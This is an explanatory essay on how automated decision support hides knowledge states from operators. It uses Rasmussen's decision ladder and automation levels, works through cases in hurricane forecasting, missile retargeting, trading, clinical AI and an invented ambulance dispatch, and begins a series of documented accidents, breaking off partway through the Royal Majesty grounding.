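# Knowledge states that automation can hide from operators, and how designers keep them visible in decision support systems

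## Knowledge states and how automation hides them

A decision support system is software that gathers information, analyses it, recommends a choice or carries one out, while a person, the operator, supervises it and remains responsible for the decision. Power plants, hospitals, cockpits and weather offices use these systems. Without the software, an operator reaches a decision through a series of reasoning steps and learns something new at each one: that an alarm needs attention, then that pump 2 is leaking, then that the leak will stop production within the hour. Each of these is a knowledge state. When software takes over some of the steps, the decision may be as good or better, but the operator may never learn what those steps would have shown.

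In early October 2026, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center had to judge where Hurricane Isaias would come ashore. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, but an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. Conventional models solve equations for how wind, moisture and heat move through the atmosphere. DeepMind's model relies on patterns in thousands of past storms, and Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that experts are uncomfortable not knowing why it gets the right answer. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, made the same complaint a year earlier in WUSF's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends*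 (2025), while calling the model the best guidance of the season.

So a forecaster can know where a storm will probably go without knowing what will take it there. Knowing the cause matters partly because different models give conflicting forecasts. Dan Brown, the Hurricane Center's operations chief, said in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. Specialists then have to decide which model best captures the storm, and to do that they need to know more than the forecasts themselves.

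### The decision ladder

The standard account of what an operator knows at each point in a decision comes from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø, the research establishment of the Danish Atomic Energy Commission. Control rooms were moving from fixed dials to computer-driven displays, and designers needed a description of the reasoning those displays had to support. In *The human data processor as a system component*, Rasmussen (1974) drew a diagram of that reasoning, which later writers named the decision ladder. He had started with a cruder model based on accident records, then reworked it while trying to analyse observations of a power plant start-up and records of what operators said as they worked (verbal protocols).

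In the protocols, practised operators rarely described how they got from one thought to the next. They mostly stated what they now took to be the case or what they were about to do. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, adds that they seldom mentioned instrument readings as numbers unless they had a prescribed value to compare them with. He thought operators said little about their reasoning more likely because much of the processing could not be put into words than because they found it hard to keep talking while they worked.

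He therefore took the knowledge states from the protocols and put them in the order a novice would have to follow. He partly inferred the steps between them from what somebody would need to do to get from one state to the next. Naikar (2010), in *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, describes the usual drawing of the decision ladder, with boxes for the activities and ovals for the knowledge states. The left leg rises through analysis of the situation, the top deals with goals, and the right leg descends through planning to action.

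The table uses the 1976 labels, which are clearer than the 1974 labels. The example is a made-up plant where heat starts to build up.

| Reasoning step | Question | Knowledge state it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Does anything need attention? | Alert | Something is wrong |
| Observation | What is going on? | Set of observations | Temperature is rising and coolant flow is low |
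| Identification | What lies behind it? | System state | More heat is going in than the coolant removes |
| Interpretation | What is the effect? | Ambiguity, where the consequences pull in different directions | Carrying on risks damage; cutting back loses output |
| Evaluation | Which goal to choose? | Ultimate goal | Protecting the equipment comes first |
| Interpretation again, with the goal settled | Which condition of the plant would meet the goal? | Goal state | Heat and cooling in balance at lower power |
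| Task definition | What has to change? | Task | Reduce the power input |
| Procedure formulation | How to do it? | Procedure | Which controls to move, in what order |
| Execution | | None: the result is an action | The operator moves the controls |

Rasmussen worried most about the identification step. Operators may compare the readings with patterns they remember, trace the fault through the plant's layout, follow chains of cause and effect, or guess and then test the guess. How much they need to identify depends on their goal. To keep the plant safe, they only need to know that heat and cooling are out of balance, because cutting power restores the balance whatever upset it. Someone repairing the plant needs to know which component failed. An operator can therefore have the knowledge state needed for one purpose but not for another.

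Rasmussen called the ladder "a very idealized description". Real operators combine steps and jump backwards as well as forwards. Rasmussen and Lind later stated in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems* (1982) that the ladder maps the routes a decision could take and does not model human performance. Designers can therefore use it to list what somebody might need to know, but it doesn't show whether a particular person ever thinks of those things in that order.

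### Shortcuts, by people and by machines

A trained operator seldom goes through every step of the ladder. Rasmussen found two kinds of shortcut. In the first, the operator perceives in one glance at the panel that "the boiler is ready for the next stage", where a novice would see a dozen separate readings. This still takes some mental work, but it leads straight to a later knowledge state. The second is an association, learned from experience, that links two knowledge states with no mental work in between. For example, an operator who knows that the boiler is ready immediately knows what to do next. During the boiler start-up, the operators often used both shortcuts in a row. They perceived the state of the plant directly, named the task and carried out a practised sequence of actions.

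On Rasmussen's account, operators return to full, conscious reasoning only if they notice some doubt about the knowledge state they have just reached. Otherwise they accept it and either stop or leap ahead. This saves a great deal of effort and explains most of skilled operators' speed, but it also narrows what they look for. The most practised operators in his records hardly read their instruments any more. They used the panel for yes/no checks on a guess they had already made, which left them poorly placed to notice anything they had not thought to check. Rasmussen and Lind warn that the same leaps can become traps when the situation is less familiar than it looks.

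Automation also creates shortcuts. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain draw them on the same ladder, as jumps past steps that a computer now performs, and use the drawing to plan what to automate. An expert's shortcut looks the same on the ladder, but it probably leaves the operator much better able to go back and do the skipped step. When a yes/no check failed, Rasmussen's operators went back and identified the state of the plant in more detail, because they knew how to do the step they had skipped. If a computer has always done that step, the operator may have no practice in it and no data laid out for it. The operator may also not doubt a definite answer on a screen, and so never start reasoning through the step.

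Rasmussen had already noticed a less obvious version of this. Operators kept track of the plant's state through many cues, including the click of relays, the noise of recorders and the feel of the plant's response to their adjustments. In an automated plant, he wrote, their sense of the plant easily stops matching what is happening. When a warning signal then appears, the operator has to start at the bottom of the ladder and work everything out from there.

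Operators who use a computer's shortcut can still keep their own understanding of the situation, however. The National Hurricane Center publishes its forecasters' reasons, and those for Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 show how much of that understanding can remain. While Melissa was still a tropical storm, the forecasters noted that its broad, lopsided structure made much strengthening unlikely in the short term. The models still predicted rapid strengthening, and all 50 runs of DeepMind's model produced at least a major hurricane. The official forecast followed the models, with rapid strengthening starting 36 hours into the forecast period.

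When the National Hurricane Center issued *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) on the morning of 25 October, about 40 of the 50 runs had Melissa reaching Category 5, the top of the scale. The forecaster, Papin, explained that aircraft radar showed the storm standing more nearly upright, that the surrounding winds were disrupting it less, and that the water beneath it was at 30 to 31°C. Papin also expected a trough over the southeastern United States to turn the storm sharply northeast. But the official forecast stayed at the upper end of Category 4 because Papin was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" while the track was so uncertain. A later National Hurricane Center discussion raised the forecast peak to 140 knots, which is Category 5, and Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane.

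Most of the DeepMind runs predicted the storm's intensity correctly, and did so earlier than the official forecast. But Papin knew the storm's condition, what would steer it and which part of the forecast was uncertain. Much of that knowledge came from aircraft and ordinary meteorology, which DeepMind's output did not supply. A published discussion is a written justification, and may not match the thinking behind it any better than Rasmussen's protocols did. It does at least show that the forecaster had formed these knowledge states and could use them to hold back.

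### Data, machine states and situation awareness

A knowledge state is different from the data on a screen. A display can carry every reading an operator needs, and the operator may still not know what is wrong, because the system state has to be inferred from how the readings relate to one another. The knowledge state "Pump 2 is leaking" exists only once somebody has inferred it from data such as "Flow in: 40, flow out: 32". Cangialosi raised this issue in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, a Hurricane Center slide talk, by showing DeepMind's forecast for Melissa under a title declaring that AI has all the answers and asking whether this was enough information to make decisions.

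A machine state is the internal condition of the equipment or the automation, whether or not anyone knows it. For equipment, this could be whether the seal on pump 2 has failed. For automation, it could be the current mode or a sensor the automation has stopped using, and an operator can understand the plant well without knowing either. Rasmussen's label "system state" is easily confused with machine state, but on the decision ladder it means what the operator believes the plant's condition to be, which can be wrong.

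Situation awareness is a broader term, which researchers generally use for a person's overall grasp of a changing situation. It includes perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what comes next. It overlaps heavily with the left leg of the ladder, where the operator observes, identifies and works out consequences, but less with the top and the right leg. A controller may have good situation awareness, following events closely and predicting them well, and still lack a knowledge state that the decision needs, such as which goal a computer's recommendation serves or what that recommendation gives up. The narrower term helps designers because they can write down the missing knowledge state as a sentence.

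### Three ways to hide a knowledge state

Automation can keep a knowledge state from an operator in three ways, which call for different repairs.

A knowledge state may be missing because no person or machine ever formed it. Rasmussen describes automatic safety systems that detect trouble late in the chain of cause and effect, at a general stage that many different faults could have led to. For example, a system might shut a plant down whenever pressure passes a limit. This protects the plant, but no person or machine has identified what went wrong. A better screen could not show the fault until a person or program had identified it.

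In other cases the computer has computed information that the display omits. Cummings and Guerlain tested a sketch of a display for controllers who would redirect missiles in flight. Their algorithm rated how well each missile fit a new target, based on the time to impact, the priorities already assigned to the missile and target, and how much longer the missile could circle. The display showed each rating as a circle, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. A controller could not tell from the circle alone whether a missile had scored badly because it would arrive late or because it already had an important target. The algorithm already used these factors, so a designer could have included them in the display.

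Finally, the knowledge may be displayed in a form the operator cannot use. Rasmussen points out that plant operators typically see a set of preselected variables, each presented singly. These may include everything needed to recognise a heat imbalance, but the operator has to piece it together one reading at a time. Rasmussen doubted that cutting the amount of data was the right answer. People can take in many details at once when the details form a pattern, as they do in a face, so he wanted displays that arranged the readings into patterns. He added that the pattern has to define the state, not merely accompany it most of the time. Otherwise, the operator will eventually see the pattern when the plant is in a different state, and will misidentify that state quickly and confidently.

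Hurricane models are hard to classify. DeepMind's network may contain something that corresponds to "a trough will turn this storm northeast" that the display omits, or it may have no such knowledge and predict the track in a way no meteorologist would recognise. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that researchers are working on ways to help forecasters understand why a model gave its answer, and he expects a more complete account in a few years. Until then, it is hard to say whether forecasters need a better display or a separate analysis.

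### Stages and levels of automation

Designers also commonly use two schemes to describe how much they have automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sort automation by whether it acquires information, analyses it, selects a decision or carries out an action. These stages roughly match the ladder. Acquisition covers activation and observation, analysis covers identification and much of interpretation, decision selection covers the choice of goal and task, and action covers the rest. A radar that tracks a storm automates acquisition, and a model that predicts the storm's path automates analysis. A program that picked which counties to evacuate would automate the decision, and one that sent out the orders would automate the action.

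The other scheme grades how much the computer does on its own. Cummings and Guerlain use a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978 and Wickens and colleagues modified in 1998. The examples below are taken or adapted from their work on the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a missile that a controller can redirect to a new target after launch.

| Levels | What the computer does | Example |
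|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The controller chooses a missile from the data, with no recommendation |
| 2 to 4 | Offers every option (2), a few (3) or a single one (4) | The computer recommends the best missile for the new target |
| 5 and 6 | Carries out its choice if the person approves (5), or unless the person vetoes it in time (6) | The computer redirects the missile once the controller confirms |
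| 7 to 9 | Acts, then always informs the person (7), informs on request (8), or informs only if it selects to (9) | The computer sifts up to 128 missiles for those with enough fuel and the right warhead, and reports the candidates |
| 10 | Does everything and ignores the person | The computer handles the whole retargeting decision |

Even its users apply the scale inconsistently. Cummings and Guerlain give a shortlist of the three best missiles as an example of level 4, but their own table defines a shortlist as level 3. More seriously, a level describes who has authority over a step and whether the person hears about the outcome, but not how much the person understands. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in when the computer reports what it did, and that report may not explain why.

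A high level of automation can therefore do less harm than a low one. Cummings and Guerlain judged that level 7 was acceptable for sifting the missiles, since fixed rules govern fuel and warheads and the controller loses nothing that a later step requires. They were much warier of even a recommendation at the top of the ladder, where the controller weighs one missile against another and may have information the algorithm lacks, such as an intelligence report that another target is about to appear. DeepMind's hurricane model would also sit low on the scale, because it only advises and the forecaster can ignore it. Yet the forecaster receives its advice without going through the identification step that would otherwise be needed.

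Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic, Kaber, that models of types and levels of automation built on human information processing may not match what operators do in complex systems, and that how people and automation interact probably depends on more than information processing. This objection applies most to predicting an operator's performance from a level number. It applies less to using the stages and levels as labels for a design, provided that the designer separately asks what the operator will no longer know when the computer takes over each step.

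## Mapping the decision and marking what automation would bypass

A designer can find many of the knowledge states that automation would hide before anyone writes the software. Cummings and Guerlain knew of no earlier work that used the decision ladder for this. They give no numbered procedure, but a designer can adapt their approach into four steps:

1. List the reasoning steps a novice would need to reach the decision without help.
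2. Write the knowledge state that each step produces as a question with its answer.
3. Draw each automation option as a shortcut, from the last knowledge state the operator would still form to the first one the computer would supply.
4. List the knowledge states that the shortcut jumps over. These are the bypassed states.

Suppose software in a plant displays "Switch to pump 3" as soon as an alarm sounds. Without the software, a novice would have to work out what is wrong (pump 2 is leaking), what the leak will do (stop production within the hour) and whether keeping production going matters more than finding the fault first. The shortcut runs straight from the alarm to the task, so the operator can switch pumps without forming any of those three knowledge states.

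The first step is based on a novice's reasoning because experts skip steps. If the designer drew only the states an expert consciously goes through, the ladder would omit the skipped ones, and nobody would notice when automation took away the operator's means of returning to them. The list should also leave open whether a person or a computer does each step. Cummings and Guerlain draw everything the decision requires first and divide up the work afterwards.

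The questions and answers in the second step are an addition to their approach, which labels knowledge states with short phrases such as "likely outcome". Writing a question and a sample answer takes longer, but it exposes vague entries. For example, "likely outcome" could mean whether the missile will hit its new target or what will happen to its original target, and a display that shows one may not show the other.

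A bypassed state may not be a problem, because the operator may never need it. Designers decide which bypassed states matter in a separate step, after mapping the decision.

### Gathering the material

If people already make the decision, the designer can read their manuals and forms and then interview them. One established interview technique is the Critical Decision Method, which Klein and colleagues published in 1989. The interviewer asks for one memorable incident, goes through it from start to finish, and stops at each decision to ask what the person was thinking, what they were unsure about, and what they did next. People are less likely to recite the official procedure when they are describing a specific incident.

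Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026), in *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, used the method with four experienced emergency call handlers at West Midlands Police in England. They transcribed the interviews, grouped remarks by phase of the call in a diagram, and checked it with the handlers. They did not draw a decision ladder, but they collected the kind of remarks that go into one. One handler had immediately graded a call as a top-priority emergency because of shouting on the line. A designer who read only the control room's forms would not learn that a handler can judge a call's urgency from background noise.

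The interviews also changed the researchers' view of what to automate. Recognizing emergencies automatically had seemed an obvious use for AI, but the handlers said that most emergencies were clear to them within the first minute. Finding the caller was a much bigger burden. When the location data was imprecise, handlers searched several systems by hand while trying to support the caller. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon conclude that computers can take over work like this, which involves little uncertainty, but that where there is a lot of uncertainty, designers should support a person's thinking rather than replace it.

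That is a reasonable first guess, but it comes from four people in one police force, all of whom had done the job for years. A new handler might find emergencies much harder to recognise. Experience can also leave gaps in the ladder, because experts tend to leave out steps that a novice would need. The interviewer can recover some of these steps by asking what a new colleague would have to look up or would probably get wrong.

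Verbal protocols depend less on memory, but the designer would still have to infer many of the steps, as Rasmussen did. The technique also suits a plant operator talking through a start-up better than a call handler, who can't think aloud while talking to a caller.

Goal-directed task analysis, a technique from research on situation awareness, starts from the operator's goals. The interviewer asks which decisions each goal requires, then what the operator must perceive, understand and predict to make each decision. It is probably the best of these methods for filling in the top of the ladder, because accounts of a single incident often leave out the goal if nobody questioned it at the time. However, a list of goals and information needs does not show the order in which operators use them, so the technique works better alongside incident interviews than in place of them.

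A designer can also ask people how they would handle an imaginary incident. Hart, Steane and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Decision Ladder to Understand Human Decision-Making Processes*, presented five members of British mountain rescue teams with a case of a person missing in a national park, and asked how they would respond with and without a drone. Two researchers built the ladder from the answers, revised it until they agreed, and sent it to an independent expert to check. This way, everyone responds to the same events, and the designer can include equipment that the team doesn't have yet. But people describe only what they think they would do. Hart and colleagues accept this, and want further checks that the ladder matches what rescue teams do.

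### When nobody does the work yet

These methods are much less useful when the job does not exist yet. Elix and Naikar (2008) describe this problem for a future Australian military airborne early-warning aircraft. Analysts had mainly drawn decision ladders for existing systems, and nobody had set out a way to draw them for future ones. Designers of nuclear plants may now face a similar problem, because today's operators can describe only part of the work in future plants. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, expect advanced and small modular reactors to be highly automated, and expect their operators to have different roles and need new information.

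Cummings and Guerlain had nobody to interview, because no controllers had ever done the job. Redirecting the Tactical Tomahawk in flight meant adding human control where there had been none. The US Navy also wanted some missiles to circle until a target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher whose position is unknown until it starts transmitting. No software existed to help controllers do this work.

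So Cummings and Guerlain worked from what the decision would require. On their ladder, the controller learns of a new target, observes how the missiles and targets are currently paired, and identifies which missiles could be used. At the top, the controller predicts the consequences of using each one and evaluates the options. The knowledge states here include the trade-offs between targets and missiles, the likely outcome, and how the new plan compares with the goal of the strike. They drew a circular arrow here because they expected the controller to repeat the prediction and evaluation several times before choosing a missile. The right leg covers defining the solution, working out the retargeting procedure and carrying it out.

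In the first shortcut, which involves no computer, a higher authority might order the controller to use a particular missile. The controller would then go straight from identifying the target to starting the retargeting, bypassing everything at the top of the ladder. This may be harmless, because whoever gave the order has presumably compared the missiles and is responsible for the choice. If software makes the same jump, the controller is responsible, and nobody may have compared the missiles.

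They then drew the automation options on the same ladder. The easiest option to judge was the search for candidate missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, which they considered suitable for at least level 7. The controller would not learn why the search had excluded missile 31, but the next step needs only the list of candidates, so they judged that automating the search would not remove any knowledge state needed later.

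Their judgement seems right for a search that finds several candidates, but their ladder does not cover a search that finds none. In that case, the controller would probably want to know which missile came closest and what ruled it out, since a missile slightly short of fuel might still reach a nearer target.

The effect of a recommendation was harder to judge. If the computer recommended only the missiles it ranked highest, the controller could go straight to a solution without considering the trade-offs, the likely outcome or the goal of the strike. Cummings and Guerlain thought some of the bypassed states might be critical to the mission but didn't say which. If the computer made and carried out the whole decision, every knowledge state on the ladder would be inside the computer.

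Cummings and Guerlain were also concerned about levels 5 and 6, where the controller can still approve or veto the computer's choice of missile. The last knowledge state before the missile changes course is whether this is the correct missile. To judge that, the controller needs the knowledge states lower on the ladder, which the software has bypassed. Cummings and Guerlain predicted automation bias, meaning that the controller would tend to accept the computer's choice even when there was evidence against it.

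The ladder also gave them a reason to look for facts that only the controller would have. The software still goes through every step of the ladder, but without the controller's other knowledge, such as a report that one missile is losing its communications. A designer should therefore make two lists for each shortcut, one of what the operator would no longer know and one of what the computer cannot receive. The second list is easy to forget because the automation's side of the drawing looks complete.

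Cummings and Guerlain kept the automated search in their next prototype but left out the recommendation, partly because of an experiment with a paper version of the display. But the two designers had made their map by reasoning about a job that nobody had done. They planned to reconsider the recommendation after watching people use the prototype and learning how those people made the decision.

### Shading the steps that software does

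A shortcut on the ladder shows what the operator skips when the automation is working, but not what the operator has to do when it can't handle the situation. Li and Burns (2017), in *Modeling Automation With Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Human-Automation Coordination*, address this by drawing one ladder for the decision and shading the steps that software does. They call the shading a layer because the ladder underneath stays the same while the division of work changes. They draw one layer for routine operation and another for an unanticipated situation, one that the designers did not foresee and the automation was not built to handle.

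They tried this on two kinds of share trading. In basket trading, a trader wants to hold many financial products in fixed proportions. Each morning the trader downloads market data, and a program sorts it into a shortlist and generates a basket of orders. The trader considers what the orders would do and then submits them all at once. If some of the orders don't go through, the trader ends up holding the products in the wrong proportions.

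In the other system, a trend-following program trades on its own. It buys when a share's 50-day average price rises above its 200-day average and a second indicator suggests it has been oversold. It then places ten rounds of orders, each for a random quantity between 400 and 800 shares. The trader can watch but doesn't have to. The program depends on being able to buy and sell at will, so it has trouble when there are too few buyers or sellers. It can also have a bug, or a political event can upset the market.

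The table shows who does each step in the four ladders.

| Reasoning step | Basket trading, routine | Basket trading, unanticipated | Trend-following, routine | Trend-following, unanticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Trader | Software | Software | Software |
| Observation | Software | Trader | Skipped, though the trader may watch | Trader |
| Identification | Software | Trader | Software | Trader |
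| Interpretation and evaluation | Trader | Trader | Software | Trader |
| Task definition | Trader | Trader | Software | Trader |
| Procedure formulation | Trader | Software | Software | Software |
| Execution | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The two unanticipated columns are identical. In both systems, the trader has to look at the data, work out what has gone wrong, decide what matters most and choose what to do, while the software sends the alert and places the resulting orders. The systems differ in how much of this the trader already does on an ordinary day. The basket trader already interprets the orders and defines the task, so only has to take back observation and identification. The trend-following trader normally does none of these steps and has to take them all back at once.

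The trend-following trader also has less room to act. The software sends its orders within milliseconds, so the trader may first have to find out whether the exchange has already processed some of them. The few options left after that include changing the program's settings and selling to limit the loss. Li and Burns add that the problem is likely to be hard, because the automation handles small fluctuations itself.

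Some analysts draw one ladder for the person and a separate one for the automation. Li and Burns think this suits a finished system whose operators must diagnose or repair the automation, since a separate ladder can show how the automation works. They recommend layers for designers who have not decided how much to automate, because those designers can shade the same ladder in several ways and compare the results.

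The four ladders are less certain than they look in the table. Trading firms are secretive, so Li and Burns relied on published descriptions and on traders who worked for a software company, and did not watch the two systems in use. For simplicity, they also assigned each step to either the trader or the software, although people and software often share a step. The shading therefore shows who is supposed to do each step. Testing would be needed to find out whether a trader could do it at short notice without having followed the market.

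### Recent ladders for AI aids

Hart and colleagues used their mountain rescue ladder to consider software that would detect people in a drone's pictures. Without the software, the person watching the video notices a possible sighting and then checks whether it fits what the team knows. If the missing person is elderly and the sighting is far from where they were last seen, the team may rule it out. A detection alert alone would create a shortcut to the task of investigating, skipping that check. The rescuers said they would not trust such an alert on its own and would look for more evidence.

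Hart and colleagues therefore suggested that the display should show, together with the alert, the object's size, speed and movement and the distance the missing person would have had to travel. They expected this to allow a different shortcut, from the information to the task. In their view a good aid makes shortcuts possible because they save time in a search, whereas Cummings and Guerlain mostly treat shortcuts as a warning. Whether a shortcut on the ladder is helpful or a warning depends on which knowledge states it skips and whether the operator has another way to get them.

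A more recent study, the University of Waterloo master's thesis *Understanding AI's Impact on Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), draws on interviews with 14 primary care clinicians in Ontario. They explained how they would handle a patient with severe anxiety and another with a suspected urinary tract infection. They went through each case twice, first with an ordinary electronic record and then with a mock-up in which AI had filled in the notes and suggested what to do. The thesis turns their answers into four ladders and counts roughly how many clinicians described each shortcut.

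In the infection case, seven clinicians described accepting the AI's recommended treatment because they assumed it was based on good data, and three would have relied on its summary instead of having a full conversation with the patient. These shortcuts exist only because of the AI. But six clinicians assumed that the infection was uncomplicated without properly ruling out problems such as pregnancy or a recurrence, and five would have repeated an antibiotic that had worked before. Both counts were the same with the ordinary record.

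A designer who had mapped only the AI version might have blamed it for all of these. The ladder for the existing work gives a baseline. States that people already skip need separate treatment, because removing the AI would not bring them back. The AI may also encourage old habits. In the anxiety case, the number of clinicians who would prescribe whatever had worked before, without considering alternatives, rose from four to six with the AI. Both the change and the group are small, the counts are estimates based on what people said about a mock-up, and some of the shortcuts in the thesis are inferred rather than stated by anyone.

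### An invented example: "send ambulance 7"

In this invented example, a dispatcher at a county ambulance service uses an aid that picks a vehicle for each emergency. At 14:10 a call comes in about a man with chest pain in the Westfield district. The dispatcher's screen shows only "Send ambulance 7" and a confirm button.

The aid has looked up which ambulances are free, calculated each one's driving time from a road map, and picked the quickest. Ambulance 7 would take 6 minutes, ambulance 4 would take 8 and ambulance 12 would take 11. The aid compares only driving times. But sending ambulance 7 would leave the Harbour district with no free ambulance, whereas ambulance 4's district has another one free.

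Ten minutes earlier, a crew reported by radio that an overturned lorry had closed Mill Road, which is on ambulance 7's route. The detour would make its journey 13 minutes long. The dispatcher heard the message, but the aid has no link to the radio. Since the screen does not show a route, the dispatcher has no particular reason to connect Mill Road with ambulance 7.

On the ladder, the aid's shortcut runs from the alert ("a man in Westfield needs an ambulance now") to the task ("send ambulance 7"). The table lists the knowledge states that the shortcut bypasses.

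| Reasoning step | Question | Answer | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Which ambulances are free? | 4, 7 and 12 | In the aid, but not on the screen |
| Identification | How soon could each one arrive? | 7 in 6 minutes, 4 in 8, 12 in 11, if the roads are open | In the aid, but not on the screen |
| Identification | Is anything blocking the way? | Mill Road is shut, so ambulance 7 needs 13 minutes | In the radio message, which the aid can't receive |
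| Interpretation | Which district would lose cover, and for how long? | Harbour, for about 50 minutes | Nowhere, because neither the aid nor the dispatcher has worked it out |
| Evaluation | What matters most? | Reaching this patient quickly, while keeping every district covered if the delay is small | Partly in the aid, as a fixed rule to pick the shortest drive |
| Interpretation, with the goal settled | What result would meet the goal? | An ambulance with the patient in about 8 minutes and one still free in each district | Nowhere |

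A dispatcher who had formed all six knowledge states would send ambulance 4, which would arrive 5 minutes before ambulance 7 and leave Harbour covered. The dispatcher in the example has no sign that anything is wrong, because "Send ambulance 7" would look the same if it were the right choice.

The last column separates knowledge the software already has from knowledge somebody would have to produce. It also shows that the aid's errors have different causes. The driving time is wrong because the aid lacks a fact, while the loss of cover comes from a rule that would leave Harbour empty even if every road were open.

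The designer can draw other options on the same ladder. If the aid listed the three ambulances with their driving times, the shortcut would end at identification, and the dispatcher would still have to think about the road, the cover and the goal. If the aid sent ambulance 7 automatically and then told the dispatcher, it would bypass the same six states as the recommendation. This is a higher level of automation, but the only difference on the ladder would be that the dispatcher could no longer stop the ambulance from leaving.

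Li and Burns's shading adds a second situation. Suppose the feed that gives each ambulance's position freezes at 14:30. Observation and identification fall back on the dispatcher, who has to radio the crews and estimate the driving times. A dispatcher who has confirmed the aid's choices for a year may not have done this recently. But the dispatcher must first find out that the feed has frozen, and the ladder for choosing an ambulance does not include this machine state. To capture it, the designer would need a second ladder for deciding whether to rely on the aid at that moment.

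### Common mapping errors

The most serious error is to draw only the routine case. On the routine ladder for trend-following trading, the trader has no required step, so a designer who stopped there might conclude that the trader needs no information. Adding an unanticipated situation helps, but the designer has to imagine it first. *Integrated System Design*, a paper on extending the set of methods that includes the ladder, argues that any small number of fixed divisions of work between people and machines will cover only anticipated events. It recommends working out which demands the automation can handle alongside people in any situation, and then how the two need to interact.

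A designer can partly do this without a list of possible disasters. For each shaded step, the designer can ask what the operator would need if the software gave no answer, and then if it gave a wrong one. The second question is usually harder because the operator also has to notice the error. In the ambulance example, it leads the designer to the frozen feed and the closed road, even if they had thought of neither before.

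Another error is to start with a piece of technology and look for a step it could do. The police interviews show the problem, since a system for recognising emergencies would have taken over something experienced handlers already did well. A designer who draws the whole decision first is more likely to notice duller but more useful candidates for automation, such as finding the caller's address.

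Designers also leave out knowledge that doesn't pass through a computer. They can easily miss shouting on a phone line or a message over the radio, because neither appears in a database or a software specification. An interviewer will find more of these sources by asking "How did you know?" after each knowledge state than by asking which screens people use.

When several people share a decision, a single ladder can suggest that everyone knows everything on it. In the rescue teams, one person flies the drone, another watches its video, and a search manager decides where to send people. The person watching the video may know that a sighting is doubtful, while the search manager knows only that there was a sighting. Labeling each knowledge state with the name of the person who holds it takes a few minutes and would reveal this difference.

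Finally, a ladder drawn as a single pass from alert to action leaves out the next decision. Hart and colleagues linked the end of their ladder back to the beginning because each search produces information that changes the plan. Each ambulance dispatch likewise affects the next one. The man in Westfield may come to no harm if the dispatcher doesn't know that Harbour has lost its cover, particularly when Mill Road is open. But that gap in the dispatcher's knowledge matters at 14:25, when somebody in Harbour calls for an ambulance.

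## What operators lose when each step is automated: documented cases

The dispatcher who sent ambulance 7 is fictional, but accident investigators have documented real operators who lost the same kinds of knowledge. Investigators can often tell when the loss began, because logs and recorders captured what the equipment was doing while the operators believed something else. The cases below follow the order of the ladder, up from the alert and then down to the action.

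In each case it matters whether a design or a fault hid the knowledge state. The design hid it if operators would not have learned it even with all their equipment working as intended, while a fault hid it if equipment that normally supplies the knowledge had stopped doing so. Skraaning and Jamieson make a similar distinction in their classification of automation failures, where designers usually choose hidden modes deliberately, even if unwisely, but nobody intends an error in a program's logic. A fault counts as hiding the knowledge only if it is in whatever informs the operator. If a valve sticks in a plant that never had an instrument to show the valve's position, the design hid the problem, even though the valve is faulty.

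### The alert: Ohio, 2003

FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, relied on software to alert its control room when a power line disconnected or a measurement passed its limit. Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the software stalled while processing an alarm, and no more alarms reached the operators. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements. The operators could have monitored the network by checking their many screens one at a time, but had no reason to think they needed to.

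The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that for over an hour nobody in the control room realized that the computers were failing. An operator first told the company's IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42. By then three high-voltage lines had touched overgrown trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

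An absence of alarms looks the same whether the network is healthy or the alarm software has stopped. The control room did show other signs of trouble. Paper charts went flat because their pens kept plotting the last valid measurement, and the screens at times took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. When two servers failed, the system automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted one of them at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not check with the operators whether the alarms worked.

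People who could see the trouble also telephoned the operators. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, called about a line that had briefly disconnected five minutes earlier. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Without alarms, the operators were unaware of the trouble, and they also treated the lack of alarms as evidence against callers who were right.

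If the operators had known, they could have checked the network by hand and asked their neighbours for readings, and they might have cut demand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. The failure spread shortly after 16:00 across an area with about 50 million people.

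A fault hid the alert from FirstEnergy's operators, and the fault itself stayed hidden because the alarm system was designed without an alarm for its own failure. The Task Force pointed out that alarm systems can include one.

### The observations: the *Royal Majesty*, 1995

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* received continuous position readings but did not know how their equipment was producing them. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot steered by these estimates for about 34 hours while wind and sea pushed the ship west. At 22:25 the next day, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought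 they were. The grounding injured nobody but cost about $7 million.

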